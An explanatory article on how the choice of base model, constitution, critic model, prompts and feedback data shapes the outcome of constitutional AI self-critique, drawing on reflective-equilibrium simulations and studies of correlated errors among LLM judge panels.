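# Multiple constitutions and mixed critic models as remedies for starting-point dependence in AI self-critique

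## What is the starting point of a self-critique loop, and how might it be diversified?

Constitutional AI is a method of training a language model in which a model criticises answers against a written list of principles, rewrites them, and then learns from the rewritten versions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* as a way to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label which outputs were harmful. The method saves a great deal of human labour, but the model that judges the answers has leanings from the text it learnt from, the instructions it received and any earlier training on people's ratings. A model with other leanings might criticise differently, and the finished assistant might behave differently as a result. Mixed critics, competing constitutions and two related proposals are meant to reduce this dependence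 on the starting point.

### One pass through the loop

A constitution here is a written set of principles that a model uses to criticise, revise or rank answers. The critic is the model that judges an answer or identifies its flaws, and it may be the model that wrote the answer.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the loop with a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model has so far been trained with human feedback on helpfulness only, so it recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The model then receives a pre-written instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the hacking and mentions possible legal trouble.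 The two instructions together make up one principle.

Since the revision has the same form as the first answer, the cycle can run again. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, drew one at random for each revision, and made four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of those prompts to try to bait a model into harmful content, and a language model generated the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model, which has been pretrained on text but not yet trained on preferences or principles, to give the revised answers directly. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

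Reinforcement learning comes next. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi request, and a feedback model, now the critic, compares them in a multiple-choice question. One version of the question asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers use the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two options, perhaps 0.8 and 0.2, as the label, so no person rates the two answers for harm. They trained a preference model, a network that gives any answer a single score, on one such label per prompt and 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers. The assistant then answers new prompts, and the training algorithm reinforces answers that score well.

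A later version, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), runs the loop without training. One model drafts an answer with the whole constitution in view, scores the draft from 1 to 5 on every principle, and critiques and revises it only if some score falls below 3. A follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains models to critique so that they can apply principles that were absent from their training. The models being trained, which include Olmo and Mistral, write the drafts, and they first learn from critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI. A judge model then rewards revisions that improve on the draft. In one variant, the judge is an earlier checkpoint of the model being trained.

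### What developers settle in advance

The starting point of a self-critique loop is everything developers settle before self-critique begins: the base model, the constitution, the critic, the prompts and the feedback data. It does not include the random seed that initialises a training run. Changing any of these five components could alter the revision.

The base model is part of the starting point. The critique instruction lists "unethical" and "illegal" among the faults to look for, but it defines neither and never mentions privacy, so the idea that a neighbour's wifi is private came from the model. If its pretraining text had come mostly from places where neighbours leave their networks open to each other, the critique might have objected only to the sneaking around, and the revision might have suggested knocking on the door and asking for the password. Bai and colleagues acknowledge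 in the closing discussion of *Constitutional AI* that, beyond helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they had left behaviour to patterns from pretraining that they did not directly control.

A new constitution would change the critique without changing the model. Under a principle that favours open discussion of technical subjects with adults, the model might revise its response to explain in general terms why old wifi encryption is weak, while still declining to help with the neighbour's network.

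Another way to diversify the loop is to keep the principle and change the critic. One model may focus on the neighbour's privacy, while another focuses on the user, who is about to install an unknown app, and so produces a revision that warns about malware. A model family is a set of models from one developer or built on one base model. In the 2022 experiments, the answers, critiques and harmlessness labels all came from a single family, Anthropic's own series of pretrained models.

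Both the critic's instructions and the users' requests are part of the starting point. Bai and colleagues added worked examples to the instructions because the model sometimes wrote a revision where it should have written a critique. If every example closes with a legal warning, the wifi revision probably will too, whereas examples that close with an offer of lawful help may lead it to address setting up the user's own connection. If the collection of requests contains no question from someone locked out of their own router, the model has little chance to learn where to draw the line between repair and hacking.

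Finally, the first answer was so obliging because the feedback data came from human raters who had rewarded only helpfulness. If they had rewarded caution, the loop might have started from a flat refusal, and the critic would have had to find another fault, such as evasiveness. This is realistic, since crowdworkers on an earlier Anthropic project did reward evasive replies to harmful requests. Human ratings are also used at the end of the process, in the preference model's helpfulness comparisons.

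The five parts cannot be cleanly separated, because every critic has a starting point of its own. A developer who uses GPT-4.1 as the critic also brings in its pretraining text, OpenAI's decisions about how it should behave, and the ratings OpenAI collected.

### The likeness to reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a similar procedure in moral philosophy. A person adjusts general principles and judgments about cases to each other until they cohere, a state called reflective equilibrium. For example, someone may accept that one should always save the greater number, yet judge it wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. They must revise the principle or the judgment, and they keep making adjustments until, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, they no longer feel inclined to revise anything. The current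 entry distinguishes a narrow form, which fits principles to the initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly, from a wide form, in which the person also weighs rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may give up any initial judgment. In both forms, the person adjusts their own views.

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares constitutional AI to wide reflective equilibrium. Raw pretraining text corresponds to unexamined moral intuitions, human preference data to more considered judgments, and the rounds of critique and revision resemble the search for coherence. The model may be critiquing its own output, much as a person examines their own beliefs.

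Brophy points out two differences between Rawls's method and a constitutional loop. First, Rawls's method allows a troublesome case to overturn a principle, and in a narrow equilibrium people revise the principles to fit their judgments. Developers usually hold the constitution fixed during training, so nearly all the change is in the judgments. Second, the designers do whatever real reflection takes place, when they read the model's outputs and decide to reword a principle. Neither difference removes the dependence on a starting point, though the second moves part of it from the model to the people who wrote the constitution.

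### A tidier version of the start

A coherent end state may be no more than a tidier version of the starting point, a worry that critics of Rawls raised decades ago. A person who sincerely judged that random killing is morally required could arrange principles and further judgments around that conviction until they were all consistent. The result could still be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "coherent fiction". Rawls granted that a person's initial judgments may affect the principles they end up with. Defenders answer that wide reflection gives people many chances to reject a bad initial judgment, though philosophers dispute whether people with different starting points would converge.

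For language models there is a more exact version. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse methods by which models improve without outside feedback, such as debate between copies of one model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a prior, in practice a pretrained model, assigns to the whole set. For two answers *a* and *b*, in the simplest (Bayesian) case,

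coherence = log₂ P(*a*) + log₂ P(*b* given *a*) = log₂ P(*a* and *b*).

In their example, the prior gives probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, in which the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else. Asked about burgers alone, a model with this prior picks mustard (0.35) over mayonnaise (0.3). Asked for the most coherent pair of answers, it picks mayonnaise for both, because log₂ 0.3 (about −1.74) is higher than log₂ 0.175 (about −2.51). The search for coherence changes the answers, but the prior determines which pair it selects. If the 0.3 were lowered to 0.16 and the other four probabilities raised to 0.21, the same procedure would select a pair without mayonnaise.

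Qiu and colleagues take this as grounds for optimism. If a pretrained model is a good approximation to the truth, making its answers consistent with one another should remove errors, and the pretraining data already supplied the supervision that seems to be missing. This is more reassuring for arithmetic than for questions of value, where a widespread pattern in the training text may be a widespread prejudice. They also do not analyse constitutional critique, in which a written principle adds some information from outside the model. How much it adds depends on how far the model relies on its own interpretation of words like "harmful".

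### Four proposed remedies

To avoid this sort of circularity, Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, required that the background theories used to test a principle rest on judgments other than those that already support it, since otherwise the test adds nothing. A critic that shares its training with the model it criticises looks weak by this standard, and one can read the proposals below as attempts to do better. Brophy recommends versions of three of them: plural constitutions, feedback from many constituencies, and models with differing moral perspectives, arguing that narrow feedback or a single constitution risks parochialism.

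- Take critics from different model families. This changes the critic, along with the pretraining and feedback that shaped it. The constitution stays as it was, and so does the base model of the assistant under training.

- Use several constitutions that compete with one another. The principles change, and Bell and colleagues designed the prompts in *Reflect* so that a developer can exchange one constitution for another without rewriting anything else. The model that interprets the principles remains the same.

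- Collect feedback from many people. This widens the preference data, or the stock of principles, as when Bell and colleagues drew the training principles for *Reflect-Reasoning* from two collections of values that people had stated for AI systems. It leaves the base model alone, and the critic too unless developers retrain it on the new material.

- Tell the critic to take an outside perspective. A perspective prompt is an instruction to criticise as a given person, culture, profession or ethical theory would, so that one copy of a model might judge the wifi answer by its consequences and another by the duties that neighbours owe each other. Only the instruction changes, and the critic keeps everything it learnt in training.

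Each proposal leaves some things unchanged, and these could matter more than what it changes. Critics from five companies may have been trained on much the same text, and a single model may interpret two rival constitutions. A large group of raters may come from a small part of the world's population, and a model playing a foreign judge may rely on its own impressions of how such a judge thinks. It is therefore unclear whether these remedies add different starting points or only repeat the same one.

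## How can less dependence be told apart from an average over similar starting points?

If reflection alone led to the same conclusions from every starting point, nobody would need mixed critics or multiple constitutions. Philosophers have long argued over whether people who reflect would reach the same conclusions, and some now run Rawls's method as a computer simulation. The debate is relevant to self-critique because people and critic models both start with particular judgments and standards for revising them. Reflection could remove differences in the judgments without changing the standards.

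### Coherence among doubtful beliefs

Brophy traces a classic objection to Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare, who held that reflective equilibrium treats people's initial moral judgments as credible without justification. Suppose someone believes that debtors belong in prison, that debt is a sign of bad character, and that bad character deserves punishment. If the person had no good reason for any of these beliefs, the fact that they fit together does not provide one.

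Defenders reply that people should first discard judgments they made in haste, under duress or out of self-interest, then test the rest against background theories, such as a theory of the person or a general social theory. Daniels required these theories to have independent support. If economists found that most people fall into debt through illness or redundancy, the belief about character would lose its support, whatever the person thought about punishment. This reply works for disagreements that such evidence can settle, but economics cannot settle whether bad character deserves punishment. Two people may agree on every fact about debt and still disagree about that.

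Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised this second difficulty in 2010. According to Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), they granted for the sake of argument that one person who reflects well reaches one equilibrium, but denied that people with different starting points all reach the same one. They also set out why this might count against the method. On this view, a good method should lead rational people who follow it faultlessly to "converge in their views over time" (quoted in Baumgaertner and Lassiter, *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, 2023).

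Kelly and McGrath proposed that reflection start only from judgments a person is already justified in holding. David Lewis was far more permissive. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats intuitions and theories alike as opinions and says the aim is to bring them into equilibrium. The stricter the rule for admitting judgments, the less justification reflection has to supply, because much of it is in place beforehand.

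In 2018, Folke Tersman considered the lack of convergence the most troubling objection to the method. He also stressed that people who learn of a disagreement have a reason to reconsider their own equilibrium, so people who at first disagree may still agree later. His earlier work distinguishes two senses of "disagreement". Two sets of beliefs differ if one contains a belief the other lacks, and they are incompatible if one contains a belief that the other implies is false.

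However, convergence would not answer Brandt and Hare's objection. If everyone starts with the same bad belief about debtors, everyone may reach the same equilibrium and still hold that belief.

### Reflection as a computer program

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules that a computer can follow. A simulated reasoner has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it currently accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory as

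score = *α*<sub>A</sub> × account + *α*<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + *α*<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to one. Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles imply many sentences, and faithfulness is higher when the current commitments preserve the initial ones. The program holds the commitments fixed and picks the best-scoring theory, then holds the theory fixed and picks the best-scoring commitments, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls along the way and that the process always stops.

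In Freivogel's trolley example, the reasoner starts with three commitments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must not kill someone to save five implies the first and third commitments and contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the reasoner adopts the principle and gives up the second commitment, because the gain in fit and simplicity outweighs the small loss of faithfulness.

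Freivogel tested how often different starts lead to the same result by generating 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences and giving each set two random starts. He counted only full equilibria, in which the score is the highest attainable and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starts led to at least one. In 2,444 pairs, each start led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) it was the same one. But the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%, although 17% of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible.

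Freivogel repeated the exercise with other weights:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs that met | Compatible pairs, before and after | Mean similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
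| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

He attributes the gain in agreement to systematicity, because a demand for simple, far-reaching theories leaves fewer theories to choose from. The first row supports his explanation for compatibility. For exact agreement, faithfulness seems at least as important, since the share of pairs that reached it was lowest where the reasoners put most weight on staying close to their initial commitments. In the last row, reflection barely brought the two sides closer.

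In a further experiment, Freivogel ran all 2,186 possible starts through each of 30 sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and they ended in only 22 different states. This large reduction is evidence against the charge that the method can justify any set of views. Yet in all 30 cases, each of the seven sentences appeared in some end state and its negation in another, so whether a given claim was accepted or rejected still depended on the start.

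The two reasoners in each of Freivogel's pairs had the same arguments and weights and differed only in their initial commitments. Two people, or two language models, may also disagree about which arguments are valid and how much simplicity matters, and the simulation does not estimate how often such pairs would reach the same position.

Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, varied the arguments instead. He asked when citizens with different moral doctrines would all accept one political conception of justice, as Rawls hoped. His model contained four doctrines, twelve judgments about particular cases and one political conception, and he ran it 70,000 times with different logical links between them. The reasoners accepted the conception in 34.7% of runs on average, but in 74.5% when all four doctrines implied it and in none when all four contradicted it or had no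 connection with it. Lohse did not measure how often two given starting points converged. His results show how far a conclusion can depend on arguments that everyone in a society shares, so a consensus there may be weak evidence of where its members began.

In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, ten reasoners each sort 32 cases, one at a time, under a rule that consists of a paradigm case and a tolerance for departures from it. Reasoners have intuitions about some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a reasoner may change the paradigm, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the case. The design guarantees that each reasoner reaches an equilibrium. When the ten started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average.

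A shared starting rule helped, but even reasoners with the same rule, intuitions and order of cases could reach different equilibria, because they resolved some conflict differently and the effects accumulated. More intuitions meant more such conflicts and more divergence. The group came close to a single equilibrium only when its members shared nearly everything, including which features of a case they treated as most important and how they tended to handle conflicts. Reasoners that mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed most often, but some of them ended up accepting no cases.

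Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results differ from Freivogel's partly because their reasoners never reopen a case they have sorted, so early choices constrain later ones, whereas Freivogel's can reverse any commitment. Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against ranking their model against that of Beisbart and colleagues, since the two represent different versions of the method. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a technical report on Beisbart and colleagues' model and three variants, likewise concludes that the right choice of model depends on the context. None of these simulated reasoners talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would make them converge faster. The percentages therefore do not carry over to language models, but there too, agreement at the end may come from whatever the reasoners had in common throughout.

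### The base model as the measure of coherence

For language models, the work of Qiu and colleagues makes it possible to say exactly which part of the start can disappear. To find a coherent set of answers, one with a high probability under the pretrained model, their procedure begins with arbitrary answers to a list of questions. It picks one question at random, draws a new answer to it in the light of the current answers to all the others, and repeats. Under certain conditions, a standard theorem then gives the long-run probability of each complete set of answers *π*:

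probability of *π* ∝ 2<sup>*β* × coherence(*π*)</sup>,

where a larger *β* favours coherent sets more strongly. The initial answers do not appear in this formula. The pretrained model's probabilities do, because coherence consists of nothing else. With enough steps, the procedure forgets where it started but keeps its measure of coherence, and that measure is the base model.

The procedure does not always forget its starting point. In the example of sauces for burgers and fries, the model gave probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and zero to mayonnaise on only one. A procedure that changes one answer at a time can never leave mayonnaise on both, because the first change would produce a pair with probability zero. If the four pairs with mayonnaise on only one each had probability 0.001 instead, taken from the pairs without mayonnaise, the procedure could leave. With *β* = 1, the first change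 away from mayonnaise would come after about 150 draws on average. With *β* = 2, which squares the probabilities before each draw, it would take about 45,000. A strong preference for coherence can thus preserve the initial answers for a very long time.

Qiu and colleagues met a related problem when they applied the procedure to school-level mathematics with a small Llama model. In early trials, it sometimes settled on a narrow set of poor answers. They stabilized it by generating half of the new answers from the initial context instead of the current one, which tied the process more closely to its start. In their best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds.

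They also measured coherence with different Qwen3 models, some only pretrained and others trained further. They tested whether the answers that scored as more coherent came from models that people rate more highly in public comparisons. As the measuring models grew larger, this match improved most for those with only pretraining and least for those trained on human preferences for helpfulness and safety. The experiment is preliminary, covering eight rated models and open-ended research questions, but it suggests that changing the measuring model changes which answers count as coherent.

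Qiu and colleagues regard this as useful. A developer who wants truthful answers can measure coherence with a pretrained model, and one who cares more about values can use a model already trained to behave well. They leave open whether the available signals determine a single best equilibrium. To show that coherence can expose moral error, they point to the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. They describe that idea as a new observation, so even in this example the correction needed something from outside the old system of beliefs.

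The formula does not cover constitutional critique, but a critic's own probabilities do similar work wherever it has to interpret a principle for itself.

### Shared and individual parts

Suppose one could place each critic's final view of an answer on a scale of caution, where higher numbers mean that the critic wants the assistant to refuse more. Critic *i* ends at

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *m* + *c* + *e*<sub>*i*</sub>.

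Here *m* is the middle of all the reasonable starting points, including those that no existing model represents. The shared part, *c*, is the distance by which all the critics miss that middle in the same direction, perhaps because their pretraining text overlaps. The individual part, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, is specific to critic *i*. We assume that the individual parts are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation *σ*.

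A panel of *n* critics that averages its members' views ends at *m* + *c* plus the average of the individual parts. That average has variance *σ*²/*n*, so the panel's typical distance from the middle (its root mean square) is

√(*c*² + *σ*²/*n*).

For two separate panels of the same size, *m* and *c* cancel when one subtracts one result from the other. Only the individual parts remain, and the typical difference between the panels is

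√(2*σ*²/*n*).

With *c* = 3 and *σ* = 2, the figures are:

| Critics in each panel | Typical distance from the middle | Typical difference between two panels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 3.01 | 0.28 |

Going from one critic to a hundred removes 90% of the difference between panels but only about 17% of the distance from the middle. A developer who replaced one panel of a hundred with another would see almost no change and might conclude that the assistant no longer depended on the choice of critics, which would be true for existing critics. But both panels would still be about 3 points too cautious, and the last column would be the same if *c* were 0 or 30.

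Averaging still helps. If *c* were 0, a panel of a hundred critics would typically land 0.2 points from the middle, compared with 2 for a single critic, and the remedy would have fully worked. But we can't use agreement between panels to tell this case from the one in the table.

What counts as shared also depends on which panels one compares. Suppose every critic from one developer is 1 point more cautious than the overall average for models, and every critic from a second developer is 1 point less cautious. Two large panels, one from each developer, would differ by about 2 points, so swapping one for the other would reveal the difference. In a panel with equal numbers from both, the developers' differences would cancel and the result would be near *m* + 3. Mixing model families would therefore remove a real dependence on the developer but would not change what the two families have in common.

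The formulas describe a simple average of independent views the critics have already formed. If the parts of those views specific to each critic are correlated, a hundred critics count as fewer than a hundred independent votes, and averaging removes less of those parts. Combining the critics' judgments during revision could also give a different result from averaging them at the end.

### If ethics has no middle

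Someone may object that moral questions have no *m*. An arithmetic question has a correct answer that a panel can miss, but there may be several defensible positions on how cautious an assistant should be about a neighbour's wifi, and no fact about their midpoint. Drawing the scale differently could also give another midpoint, so "3 points too cautious" would have no clear meaning.

The midpoint simplifies the arithmetic, but the argument requires only a reasonable starting point that the panel leaves out. Suppose every critic on a panel treats a household's wifi as private property, while some people reasonably regard an open network as something neighbours share. The critics may agree closely about requests to use such a network, and a second panel that treats wifi as private may agree with the first. Their agreement doesn't show where a loop would end if it started from the other view.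 Instead of *c*, one can measure the distance between the panel's result and the result from the omitted starting point.

Someone still has to judge that the omitted starting point is reasonable, and people may dispute that judgment. But it claims less than saying that one position is correct, and even a pluralist can accept it. Rawls thought that people who reason freely in a liberal society will arrive at incompatible but equally reasonable doctrines. Freivogel similarly concludes from his simulations that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one set of views. On either account, agreement among critics with similar starting points is weak evidence that other reasonable starting points would lead to the same views.

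### Swapping, adding and crossing starting points

A swap test replaces one starting point or panel of critics with another and measures how much the final model changes. For example, a developer might train two assistants that differ only in their panel, give both the same unseen requests, and count how often one helps and the other refuses.

The count means little without a baseline. In Freivogel's simulation, nearly a quarter of the starts that reached a full equilibrium could reach more than one such equilibrium, because the program broke ties at random. Training a language model also involves chance, so the developer should first repeat the training with the same panel. If two runs with the same panel disagree on 5% of requests and two runs with different panels disagree on 6%, the choice of panel made little difference. If the runs with different panels disagree on 20%, the assistant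 clearly depends on which panel the developer chose.

A large change under the swap test therefore shows dependence. A small change may mean that the loop overcame the differences between the critics, that the panels were alike from the start, or that the critics had so little influence that no panel would have made much difference.

Adding a starting point known to lie outside the panel helps to distinguish less dependence from an average over similar starting points. The developer needs independent evidence of this, such as a set of requests on which a group of people consistently disagree with every critic on the panel. The added starting point should also be one that the panel could reasonably have included. A critic that favours random killing would show that critics can influence the result, but leaving it out of the panel would not be a defect.

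The effect of adding a critic to a panel depends on how much weight the new critic gets. If a panel's critics end on average 3 points above the middle, adding one that ends 5 points below it lowers the average to 1.4 in a panel of four, but only to 2.92 in a panel of a hundred. The larger panel looks more robust only because the new critic has less weight in its average. A fairer test is to run a second loop from the new critic's starting point alone and compare the distance between the two starts with the distance between the two results. If the starts are 8 points apart, results 1 point apart would show that self-critique has removed most of the dependence, while results still 8 points apart would show that it has removed none, however well the original panel's members agree.

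Freivogel's similarity scores allow the same comparison. With his main weights, the average difference between two sets of commitments (one minus their similarity) fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. With the weights that gave most importance to faithfulness, it fell from 0.46 to 0.45. By this measure, his reasoners kept most of their initial differences even where reflection brought them closer.

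Neither test shows which part of the starting point is responsible. A developer would need a factorial design to find out, training a model for every combination of several base models, constitutions and critics. Three of each give 27 combinations, and repeating each combination three times takes 81 training runs. This would be expensive, although using small models would reduce the cost.

The combinations matter because the parts may interact. Suppose base model A reaches a caution score of 2 with constitution 1 and 6 with constitution 2, while base model B scores 6 with constitution 1 and 2 with constitution 2. Someone who started with A and constitution 1 would find that changing either the base model or the constitution adds 4 points. They would expect changing both to give a score of 10, but the actual score is 2. Switching from constitution 1 to constitution 2 raises A's score by 4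 points and lowers B's by 4, perhaps because the two models interpret the same words differently. Someone who averaged over the base models would miss this, because both constitutions average 4, and might conclude that the wording makes no difference.

The results would indicate which remedies are worth trying. If the final behaviour varied mostly with the base model, new critics and new principles could do little about the largest source of dependence. If it varied mostly with the critic, there would be a good case for a mixed panel of critics. If a constitution's effect changed from one base model to the next, a developer could not count on a set of competing constitutions to work the same way in another company's model.

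A factorial design, like a swap test, cannot reveal a leaning that all its base models and critics share. At least one base model, constitution or critic should therefore come from outside the usual range. The developer must also check the quality of the final assistant, since an assistant that refuses every request will be the same from every starting point. The tolerance-changers in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation are a mild case of this problem, because they agreed more often than the others but sometimes did so by accepting nothing.

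Qiu and colleagues tested a small part of this design. They changed the model that measures coherence, but stayed within one model family and had no constitution to vary. Bai and colleagues also stayed within one family, so their results cannot separate the base model's influence from the critic's. It is unclear from these studies whether anyone has since run the full design on a self-critique loop.

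## Do critics from different model families make different mistakes?

Using a mix of critic models reduces dependence on any one of them only if they make different mistakes. Researchers have studied this mainly outside self-critique, by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors. Models from different families make somewhat different mistakes, but their errors overlap much more than one would expect from the number of companies building them, and the overlap tends to be greater among more capable models.

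### From Condorcet's jury to Kish's formula

The hope that a panel will judge better than its members goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority voting. Under his jury theorem, if jurors vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, approaching certainty. Nine independent critics who each judge 70% of cases correctly would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time.

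Critics' votes are independent if, on a question whose answer we know, learning that one critic was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was. If nine critics are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, the panel is also right 70% of the time. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when independent critics are each right less than half the time. On a kind of question where each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine would be right about 27% of the time. Voting can therefore make a common prejudice worse, because the majority outvotes the critics that happen to escape it on a given case.

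Real panels fall between full independence and exact copying. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys says roughly where. If *k* critics make errors with a mean pairwise correlation of *r*, their effective number of votes is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is *σ*²/*k* for *k* independent judgments. If each pair of judgments has correlation *r*, the variance becomes *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judgments whose average would have the same variance.

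For nine critics and *r* = 0.391, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. A hundred such critics would count as 2.52 votes. Because the critics share part of their errors, no number of them could count as more than 1/*r*, or about 2.56 votes.

A high effective number of votes does not rule out a shared bias that is the same on every item, because the formula relies on correlation, which measures only whether critics' errors vary together from item to item. Nine critics who were all too cautious by the same amount on every item, and otherwise erred independently, would have a correlation of zero and count as nine votes.

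### Nine judges and about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

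On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one item. When the judges all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with Kohli's figure of about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. A second calculation, which does not assume that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, gave 2.16 effective votes instead of 2.18.

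Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, and AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two hypotheses is the better explanation. RewardBench involves choosing the better of two answers to a request, which makes it the closest of the four sets to the comparisons in constitutional AI's second stage.

| Items | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes |
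|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli simulated judges who vote independently but keep their real error rates. The real panel falls short of this prediction partly because some items are hard for everyone. To account for this, the simulation used different error rates depending on how much the 100 people agreed on an item. This explained 7% of the shortfall on MNLI with three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten. An item could still be hard for models in a way that it isn't for people, but that would be a weakness the models share, which is the kind of dependence in question.

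The best single judge is a hard standard for the panel to meet, because a developer can't tell which judge is best without the right answers. The average judge was right on about 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel can therefore protect a developer from choosing a poor critic, even when it is no more accurate than the best one.

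Mixing model families did little to make the judges' errors more independent. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 in the two same-family pairs and averaged 0.39 in pairs from different families. Nine judges would count as 2.0 independent votes at a correlation of 0.44 and 2.2 at 0.39. Two same-family pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but the three highest correlations in the panel were between models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the panel fell to 1.93 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

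More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much either. One standard method, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their known accuracy raised it to 72.2%. Across the four sets, the best of these results closed 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. No weighting could have recovered the right answer on the 51 items that every judge got wrong.

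Changes to the prompt made almost no difference, except when the judges reasoned in writing before they answered. Their errors then became more alike, and the panel fell to 1.94 votes. Critics that explain themselves at length are therefore not necessarily more independent than critics that only choose an option.

Human labels were more independent than the models' votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set. By Kish's formula, this implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of 6 to 12 votes, however many labels are added, compared with 2.6 for the models. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew the labels at random from the pooled answers instead of following actual groups of people, and because the same pool supplied the answer key.

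### The same wrong answers, especially from better models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is more specific than measuring whether models fail on the same questions, which could mean only that they find the same questions hard. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

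Chance may be too low a baseline, because multiple-choice questions often include one tempting wrong option, and people who err might also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues give no human comparison. But their data also show which models agree most, and a tempting option cannot fully explain why those models agree more than others.

On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed in error about 7 points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more. Agreement was 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, a shared company added only 2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added 13 or 14. Kim and colleagues lacked consistent information about the architecture of the HELM models, many of which are proprietary, so the effect of accuracy there may partly reflect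 similar designs. On both leaderboards, though, more accurate models had more errors in common even when they came from different companies.

A company name can also be a poor guide to a model's origin. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A developer who put both on a panel would be using nearly the same critic twice.

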